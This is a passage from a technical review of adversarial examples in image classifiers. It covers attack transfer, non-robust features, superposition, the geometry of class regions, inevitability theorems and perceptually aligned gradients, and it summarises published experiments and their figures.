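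A transferred untargeted attack on a dog image succeeds if the second network scores any of the 999 other classes above "dog". A targeted attack succeeds only if "cat" scores above all 999 others, so the second network must have learned similar features for cats and weighted them similarly against every other class. Naseer and colleagues attribute poor targeted transfer to attacks that follow one model's class boundaries, which differ between models. They instead trained a generator to change images so that their features matched those of many real images of the target class, even after random crops and colour changes. Other networks classified the generator's images as the target class about 27% to 46% of the time.

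Ordinary targeted attacks can transfer well when there are fewer classes and the networks are more similar. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) attacked one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A newly trained ResNet-18 classified the resulting images as the target class 52.1% of the time.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran's comment was one of six that *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, published in August 2019 with the reply from Engstrom and colleagues. It shows that a targeted attack can also succeed without using features that other networks share. The attack lowers

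L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target, y is the true class and the fᵢ are ten other ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. The first term pushes f toward the target, and the second keeps the other ten on the true class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of networks trained on the relabelled images.

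| Attack | Reaches target on f | Reaches target on a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring attack works almost as well on f, but a network trained on its images learns only the visible objects under their wrong names. Crawford and colleagues got a similar result in their replication. Networks trained on images from ordinary attacks with fixed targets reached 33.4% accuracy on real photographs, and those trained on images from non-transferring attacks reached 7.8%.

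Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing every accidental flaw from a network would still leave it vulnerable. They also saw support for their account of transfer, since the images that didn't transfer were the ones a new network learned nothing from.

They also argued that networks trained on the fixed-target images learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible objects. Their own figures of 43.7% and 16.2% support this, but Nakkiran's are mixed. With ordinary PGD and an ℓ2 budget, the static had only slightly more influence than the objects, and with an ℓ∞ budget the objects had more. Which has more influence evidently depends on the attack and perhaps on the network, but in both cases the new network learned something from the static that was true of real photographs.

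Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns in the data. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 is trained on 10,000 of these images until it fits 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel changes its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gives a robust network, so the vulnerability here comes from memorising wrong labels.

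Two of the comments criticised the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose someone takes a useful, robust feature, such as overall brightness, and adds a large multiple of a pattern that never occurs in real images. On real images the combined feature still equals brightness, so it counts as useful. An attacker can reverse it by adding a small amount of the pattern, so it also counts as non-robust, although nothing in the data is fragile. Nakkiran concluded that the definition is vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) described similar combinations. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows them, but pointed out that they could not produce the fixed-target result, because the attack would change only the useless pattern and the new network would learn to associate the robust part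 with the wrong class. The experiment is therefore better evidence for useful, fragile patterns than the definition is.

Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from images that another model has simply mislabelled, and suggested that the new network in the fixed-target experiment was copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but noted that the effect appears across different architectures, so the new network must be copying features rather than weights. Those features must be useful on real photographs for the new network to classify them well. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer added that a network can learn to classify images from only their finest detail, which looks meaningless to people.

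Crawford and colleagues later estimated how often ordinary attacks rely on shared features. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the original class and the target class. The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ratio below 10%, meaning that the attack exploited something specific to one network.

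| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

On a standard network, the smallest attacks mostly exploit individual flaws, but at a budget of 8/255 almost all attacks change something that the copies share. On a robust network, this happens only at much larger budgets. The smallest change that moved the shared features enough to fool the network had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.38 for the standard network and 1.61 for the robust one.

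These figures may overstate the role of real features in the data, because copies of one architecture could also share flaws. In a second test that partly addresses this, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring images kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and most went back to their true class. Ordinary attacks therefore rely on patterns that survive such changes, as real features of a class should.

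### Packing many features into few dimensions

Non-robust features account for why the static contains useful information, but they don't explain how a network combines so many faint patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the vulnerability comes from the way networks store features. A layer with n outputs has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the value the network reads for feature j is

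aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

when each direction has length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, each with the sign that adds to the interference, and the total can then be large. This would also explain why the static looks like noise to people.

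Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When each feature is active less often, the network represents more of them and generally becomes more vulnerable. Adversarial training instead led the networks to represent fewer features, and in one pair they compared, the average interference was about half as large in the robust network.

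The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few entries in a long list of learned features. For a given number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust ImageNet networks more accurately, which suggests that the features overlap less. Adversarial training may instead make a layer's outputs less varied and so easier to rebuild, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced overlap. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. A single gradient step, which is a weaker attack, raised it only to 128.

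Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. Their artificial task gives each class its own inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network has to squeeze all the classes through a smaller hidden layer. If Wₑ holds the weights into that layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions from which the network reads the original and target classes, the best ℓ2 attack is proportional to

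Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

PGD found nearly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer was large enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The network's answer changed only when a different class really had the largest total.

The same task offers another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Shared structure in the data can therefore make attacks transfer even when the vulnerability comes from compression.

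In image classifiers, interference predicted the effects of attacks well only when the network had few dimensions for representing the classes. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a small layer before the output of CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared how each attack affected the other classes with how much the class directions overlapped. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with the larger layer, so either the important interference occurs earlier in the network or something else also makes it vulnerable. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

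Superposition does not rule out non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images teach a new network about real photographs because the attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, but they did not test this on relabelled images. Stevinson and colleagues add that a feature's robustness may depend on the network as well as the data, since a feature that is robust when its direction is separate from the others can be fragile when it overlaps with them. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that images rebuilt from a robust model's features still left an ordinary network vulnerable.

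## Measuring how close every class lies in image space

Non-robust features and superposition explain what an attack adds to a picture, while a geometric explanation concerns where the target class lies in pixel space. If the images that a network labels "cat" are spread widely enough through this space, some of them lie close to any photograph of a dog. In 2026, one group of researchers estimated how widely each class spreads, and another measured how the distance to a wrong class changes with image size.

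### Sampling the images a network accepts

The first group studied a network's perceptual manifold for a class, their term for all the images that the network confidently assigns to that class. To sample it, they start from noise, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then step repeatedly along the gradient of the target class's log probability, clipping the values to the valid range, until the probability passes a threshold (80% in their ImageNet tests). This is a targeted attack that starts from noise instead of a photograph and sets no limit on the total change to the image.

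With up to a million such images per class, they compute the variance of the collection in each of its principal directions, λ₁ to λ_D, where D is how many numbers an image contains. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR equals k. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, PR is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is in one of them.

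| Images of one class | Numbers per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 model | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 models | 3,072 | about 250 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |

CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text description, gave similarly high values. The values were just as high in a control that used a string of random letters as the description. The images for both kinds of text looked like noise.

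Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and robust ImageNet models showed the same trend. The networks with the lowest ratios produced some recognisable samples. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. One with 60.04% produced recognisable dogs and horses, at 307 and 289. A third, with 43.21%, produced nothing recognisable, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The starting point probably affects whether samples are recognisable. Santurkar and colleagues drew their seeds from each class's typical colours instead of pure noise, and their robust classifier produced recognisable pictures of many classes.

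### Why more dimensions mean shorter distances

The researchers explain the link to adversarial examples with a simple model. Suppose the class fills a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a typical radius of R, placed at random in pixel space. A random image and the ellipsoid's centre differ in each coordinate by a mean square of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid extends in d directions, so a point inside it can match the image in those directions if R is large enough. The other D − d differences remain. The expected squared distance is about

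(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

For a wide ellipsoid and D = 3,072, this gives 510 when d is 10, 470 when d is 250, and only 2 when d is 3,060. In this model, cutting the dimension from 3,060 to 250 puts the class much farther away, but cutting it further to 10 adds little distance.

The measured squared distances from noise follow the same pattern, ranging from nearly 0 for the highest-dimensional classes to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. The match is only rough, because the squared distance predicted by the model cannot exceed D/6, or 512. The measured distances are upper bounds, since gradient ascent finds a point in the class but not necessarily the nearest one.

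These distances are also much larger than the ones used to measure robust accuracy. A squared distance of 600 is an ℓ2 distance of about 24.5, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. A class can be far from random noise and still have members very close to a particular photograph. To check this, the researchers also measured the distance to the "truck" class from photographs of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances correlated strongly across models.

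### How much of the estimate comes from the starting noise

The participation ratio of about 3,060 is almost exactly what the starting noise would give if the network left it unchanged. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is D, the number of values in each image, which is 3,072 here. N samples give a lower estimate, about D/(1 + D/N), or 3,063 for a million samples. For images with 150,528 values, a million samples of pure noise would give about 130,800, close to the figure for the standard ResNet-50. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) warns that the participation ratio, like other measures of overall dimensionality, depends on the number of samples. The researchers checked how their estimates changed with sample size. The CIFAR-10 estimates levelled off near a million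 samples, but those for CLIP and the standard ImageNet model did not, so the researchers describe those as lower bounds.

Noise therefore needs very little change before a standard network classifies it as a cat, so the participation ratio mostly measures the noise. The frequency spectrum of the samples supports this, because for standard networks it is flat, like that of white noise. A critic who repeated the estimate starting from uniform colours got a participation ratio of about 3. That estimate probably reflects its starting points too, since a uniform colour has three degrees of freedom (red, green and blue).

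The short distance from noise to the class does not depend on this dimension estimate. After a small change, the network confidently classifies nearly any noise image as a cat, and the check with photographs shows that the class is close to them as well. But that check doesn't show that the dimension estimate would hold for different starting images. Dimension and distance are also not independent measurements, because reaching the class on a robust network requires a large change to the noise, which overwrites the variation between starting points and lowers the participation ratio.

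The researchers also estimated dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the farther distance to the nearer one exceeds m with probability m^(−d), so in high dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. This method gave about 24 dimensions for photographs and about 150 for the most robust models. In high dimensions it needs far more samples than anyone can collect, and the estimates were still rising at a million samples, though the models stayed in the same order. These samples also began as noise, so the second estimate is not an independent check on the effect of the starting point.

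The comparison with people has a different weakness. The networks' samples include anything the network accepts, but the human samples are only natural photographs, even though people can also recognise a cat in a noisy picture or surrounded by static. The same critic added noise that left the object visible, which raised both estimates for human-recognisable pictures to about 250, roughly the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

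The researchers call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, but high dimension does not guarantee large volume. A long thread wound evenly through a room can pass within a centimetre of every point while taking up almost no space, yet points sampled along it would have a participation ratio of 3. Adversarial examples require only that the class pass close to each photograph, so the explanation could be right about distance even if the claim about volume is wrong.

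### Slicing through pixel space

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had estimated the dimension of such sets without relying on how the samples spread. Two flat surfaces in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. Fort and colleagues took a training image from another class, chose d random directions, and used gradient descent to change the image only along those directions. They found the smallest d at which the target class reached a probability of 50%, and took D − d as the dimension of the class.

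For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, every class had a measured dimension above 3,000, out of 3,072 for the whole image space. An attacker who can change an image by any amount therefore needs only about 70 random directions to reach any chosen class. Fort and colleagues report that drawing the starting images from other distributions made no difference.

The dimension this method measures also depends on distance. In the underlying theory, a set's effective dimension depends on how much of the view from the starting image it fills, and a nearby set fills more than a distant one of the same shape. The high values are still good evidence that each class is easy to reach from almost anywhere.

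Among many ordinary networks trained with different settings, however, those with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and to common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Averaging several networks also lowered it but improved accuracy.

Both trends can be real, because the two studies compare different networks and different kinds of robustness. But both are correlations, and together they make it hard to treat dimension as a simple cause of robustness. None of the 18 networks in the 2026 comparison was trained to reduce the dimension of its classes, and adversarial training could lower the dimension as a side effect of moving classes further from ordinary images. A causal test would have to reduce the dimension directly and check whether robust accuracy rises.

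### Concentration of measure

According to an older argument, closeness may be unavoidable in high dimensions, whatever the network. The argument is based on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any set that fills half of the space.

On the surface of an ordinary globe of radius 1, about 45% of points are more than 0.1 from the northern hemisphere. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in seven million are. A random point on that sphere has a squared length of 1 shared among 3,072 coordinates, so each coordinate is typically only about 0.018. Nearly every point therefore lies close to the equator. In n dimensions, the share of points more than ε from a hemisphere is at most

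√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

A hemisphere is also the worst case, because any other set covering half of the sphere has at least as many points within ε of it.

Small sets are close to most points too. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the unit sphere is only about 0.04 from a typical point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of geometry to artificial data on two concentric spheres. They proved a bound relating a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest mistake, so even a very accurate classifier can have mistakes close to most of its inputs.

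Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, which fill a cube because every number lies between 0 and 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube covers at least half, so almost every point is close to it. Call a point of the chosen class safe if no change of ℓ2 norm up to ε takes it out of the class's region. The safe points have a total volume of at most

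exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

At ε = 2, this is about 0.00003% of the cube, whatever the image size. For a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 norm of 2 is a root-mean-square change of 1.3 brightness steps.

Images of a class could still crowd into the small safe volume. To limit this, the theorem assumes that the density of the class never exceeds some value U, where evenly spread images have a density of 1. The share of the class that is safe is then at most U times the safe volume. An image from the class is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

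1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from its proof.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including a perfect one, so it is more general than any experiment on particular networks. But it depends heavily on U. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not the dimension. They enlarged small images by copying each pixel into a block, which adds dimensions but no information. An attack on the small image can be enlarged in the same way, with the same average change per pixel value.

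### Why the theorem says nothing about photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether U is small enough for real images. They took all the images of a class, found their principal directions, and drew the smallest box aligned with those directions that contained every image. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

The cube has volume 1, so a larger λ means the class occupies a smaller part of it. The calculation needs more images than dimensions. Most of their data had only a few hundred originals per class, so they flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered these to make at least 30,000 images per class.

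For photographs of food at 64 × 64, λ averages 1.53. With n = 12,288, the box fills about e^(−18,800) of the cube. If the whole class fits inside, its density must reach at least e^(18,800) somewhere, and U must be at least that large. Writing γ for the mean squared error, ε²/n, the guaranteed probability becomes

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

This is far below zero unless γ is close to λ/π, or about 0.49. Turning any picture uniformly grey takes a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker can make changes larger than those needed to erase the picture. The attacks in their experiments typically needed a mean squared error between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

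The measured λ also rises with resolution, from an average of 0.82 for food at 32 × 32 to 2.27 at 96 × 96. Part of this rise may come from the method. At 96 × 96, there are only slightly more images than the 27,648 dimensions, and many are altered copies of the same originals. The box is then probably too tight, and a new photograph of the same dish would often fall outside it in some direction. Even at 32 × 32, with about ten images per dimension, the theorem is nearly as uninformative as at 96 × 96.

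An empty bound doesn't prove that robust classification is possible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its images in an exponentially small volume. When the classes are equally common, this must be true of every class. This is because if a classifier resists every change up to ε, the images it gets right must lie at least ε inside the region for their class. In high dimensions, that inner part holds only a tiny fraction of the region's volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

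Packing each class into a small volume is not enough for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could occupy the same volume. If the volumes are also more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier can assign each class every point within ε of its volume. Pal and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose density grows without limit around one point on a sphere. U is then infinite, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee, and a single flat cut separates the classes robustly.

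The measurements of λ suggest that photographs meet the packing condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check how far apart real classes are. But people rarely mistake a dog for a cat because of faint noise, which suggests that the classes are far enough apart that small changes don't move an image from one to another.

### Changing resolution while keeping the content

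The theorem could not settle the question, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran an experiment. They shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same. They used three datasets. The first shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and the second shows 30 kinds of food. The third contains pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one.

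The researchers trained 192 networks, using four architectures for every dataset and size and training each in four ways: normally, adversarially, on JPEG-compressed images, and on images cleaned by a denoising network. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These distances are calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

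| Task | Fall in mean squared error, 64 to 400 | Typical change per number, in brightness steps | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 15-fold | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 6-fold | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| AI generators | 23-fold | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The larger images contain 39 times as many numbers, so the mean squared error would fall 39-fold if the attack needed the same ℓ2 distance at every size, and would not fall at all if it needed the same average change per number. In all three tasks, the error falls, but by less than 39-fold. The other two tasks therefore follow the same pattern as food, with a smaller average change but a longer ℓ2 distance for larger images.

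By both measures, some standard networks became easier to fool. For a ResNet-50 trained normally to identify AI generators, the ℓ2 distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16. That task probably depends on faint traces that each generator leaves and that shrinking the picture removes, so the network has more fragile patterns to use at full size.

The experiment supports a causal claim about resolution, because the researchers set the resolution and kept the photographs and training methods the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, since larger versions also contain finer detail. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it, so its network always receives the same number of inputs. On food, the error needed to fool a normally trained classifier built on CLIP still fell 6.5-fold between the smallest and largest images. The extra detail and the attacker's finer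 control over the picture could explain that fall, but a larger network input cannot. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

### What it costs to choose the class

If every class is close to every image, a targeted attack should need a perturbation not much larger than an untargeted one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the most robust networks. The table gives the ratio of the ℓ2 distances the two attacks need for a 90% success rate. Each value is the square root of the ratio they report, which is for mean squared error.

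| Task and target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, average target | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Seeds, hardest target | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food, average target | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food, hardest target | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| AI generators, average target | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| AI generators, hardest target | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

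A targeted attack has to move an image about 1.5 to 2 times as far as an untargeted one for an average target, and about 1.7 to 2.6 times as far for the hardest target. No two classes were too far apart for the attack to succeed. These tasks have at most 30 classes, though, and the hardest target among a thousand classes could be farther away.

The ratio generally falls as resolution increases for seeds and food, but for AI generators it falls and then rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations in very small changes. It may also occur because the most robust network for this task has a different architecture at resolutions 64, 256 and 400. The absolute gap in mean squared error shrinks on every task, but for food the gap in ℓ2 distance grows from about 1.7 to 3.2 because both distances increase.

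They prove a targeted version of the inevitability theorem as well. If the network assigns at least a share V of the cube to the target class, aiming at that class adds at most about

√(ln(1/V)/π)

to the ℓ2 distance in the guarantee. For a class with a thousandth of the cube, this is 1.5, and for one with a millionth it is 2.1, at any image size. In a large image, either distance is tiny per number. The logarithm explains how a small target region can still be close to nearly everything.

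The theorem has the same problem with U, so it too guarantees nothing for real photographs. It also assumes that every class keeps some minimum share of the cube as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the average share among m classes is 1/m. But most of the cube consists of noise images, and an accurate classifier could assign nearly all of them to one class. The measured ratios are therefore better evidence than the theorem that targeted attacks need only small changes to an image.

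### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems concerns untrained networks. These theorems make assumptions about the weights instead of the images, so their conclusions don't depend on how tightly photographs are packed.

A small change to an image can reverse the sign of a random linear score. If w is a random direction in d dimensions, the score w · x typically has a magnitude of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, so moving x by about ‖x‖/√d along w reverses its sign. A 224 × 224 colour image with typical values near 0.5 has a norm of about 194, and √d is √150,528, or about 388, so the ℓ2 distance is about 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a distance similar in scale, 0.96 on average, on a trained ImageNet classifier.

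Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, are harder to analyse because they apply the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses concentration of measure on rotations. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights the opposite way, and a rotated set of random weights is just as likely as the original. So each of the two possible answers covers a substantial share of the rotations of an image. By concentration, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the other answer.

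The proof covers random ReLU networks of any fixed depth. For activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), only the first layer has to be random. The proof shows that a nearby adversarial example exists but gives no way to find it. The single step described earlier, from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, finds one with probability at least 95%, at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. That result requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too quickly, and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Both theorems concern a choice between two classes, so neither covers reaching one class among many.

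The guarantees are also weak at realistic sizes. The dimension in Daniely's theorem is the number of values the input has at each position. A colour photograph has only three, or 768 if the network first cuts it into 16 × 16 patches. Even with 768, a 95% guarantee allows a change of up to about 39% of the image's norm for activations with the symmetry above, when the patches resemble one another.

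A network with random weights can be vulnerable even though it has had no training data from which to learn non-robust features. The proofs of this apply to random weights, which training changes, so they don't explain why trained networks are vulnerable. Adversarial training can make a network with the same architecture resist small changes, so convolution alone does not make vulnerability inevitable after training.

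## Testing why robust gradients resemble the target class

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but that alone doesn't explain why following the remaining gradient makes an image of a dog look like a cat. Researchers have tested several explanations by making networks robust without adversarial training, by training networks directly to have gradients that resemble the target class, and by comparing a classifier's gradient with an image generator's.

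### What a small budget penalises

For a small budget, the loss near an image is roughly linear. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the most damaging change is then a single sign step, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best choice follows the gradient itself and raises the loss by ε times the gradient's length. In both cases

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖∗

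where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, meaning ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget.

Suppose the first term, the ordinary loss, is 0.14 and the 150,528 gradient entries have an average size of 0.001. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the second term is about 2.4, or 17 times the first. Training can then lower the total by making the network ignore a pattern, as long as this shrinks the second term by more than it raises the first. The network therefore stays sensitive only to patterns that improve its accuracy enough to offset what they add to the second term.

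This approximation works fairly well in practice. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* compares networks trained on attacked images with networks trained to have small gradients, and finds nearly the same results when the norms match as above. All the methods, including PGD training, gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. On ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that penalising the gradient on unaltered images gives more than 90% of the best robustness then available, using 63% of the computation. The penalty works only with smooth activation functions, probably because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump just beyond the point where training made it small.

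But the penalty treats every direction in pixel space alike and contains no information about what people see. It explains why the gradient shrinks, but not why the remaining gradient looks like a cat. It also describes only small changes to each training image, while a large-budget attack makes much larger ones.

### Early gradient penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks on digits and letters to minimise

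L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

a method that Drucker and Le Cun had introduced in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. It roughly doubled the training time per batch. The penalised networks resisted attacks made for other networks but remained vulnerable to attacks made for them. Their gradients looked smoother and easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks.

In a pilot study, 11 people looked at images that an attack had altered until the network gave the target label. On MNIST, they chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%, a small difference given that only 11 people took part.

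Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that adversarially trained networks had only slightly clearer gradients than ordinary ones. But they generated their training attacks with a single sign step, a method that gave Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network no resistance to PGD. Ross and Doshi-Velez's result is therefore weak evidence about current adversarial training.

### Robustness from averaging over noise

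Tsipras and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training owes its realistic features to the kind of min-max contest that also trains a GAN. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested a form of robustness that needs no such contest. Randomized smoothing turns a network F into a new classifier that averages F's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

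F̂(x) = average of F(x + u), with each entry of u drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

A small change to x hardly affects this average, because the clouds of noisy copies around the old and new images overlap almost completely. If the top two classes have average probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is about 0.53. The guarantee is probabilistic because the averages come from a finite number of random samples.

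Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had been trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. They then ran a targeted attack with an ℓ2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The images took on recognisable features of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. The same attack on a standard network made the images look grainy.

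With noise of σ = 0.25, the attack produced features of the target class scattered around the picture, while with σ = 1 it tended to produce one coherent object. Even the better images could lack overall structure. When Kaur and colleagues generated a solar dish from a random seed, they got several overlapping dishes.

They judged all these images by eye, but the contrast with the standard network is clear enough to show that aligned gradients do not require adversarial training. The role of smoothing is less clear. The smoothed network's gradient is the average of the original network's gradients at noisy copies of the image, so anything that varies randomly between copies cancels out. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical ℓ2 norm of 194, far more than the distance covered by the guarantee. Averaging over such a wide area could reveal an object's shape even if robustness played no part.

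### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the right gradient direction:

L(x, y) + λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇ₓZ(x)ₜ, g(x, t)) ]

The sum covers every class t, and moving the image in the direction g(x, t) should make it look more like class t. Training used no attacked images and did not directly penalise the gradient's size.

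Nobody has a true value for g, so they tried four substitutes. Three point from the image x toward a representative rₜ of the target class, so that g(x, t) = rₜ − x. The representative is a single arbitrary photograph, the average of the class, or the photograph in the class nearest to x. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. Bayes' rule, which lets a classifier guide such a model, also works in reverse:

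∇ log p(t|x) = ∇ log p(x|t) − ∇ log p(x)

The diffusion model estimates both terms on the right, one with the class label and one without it. Ganz and colleagues first added moderate noise to the image, because with too little noise the two terms are nearly equal, and with too much the result no longer depends on the image.

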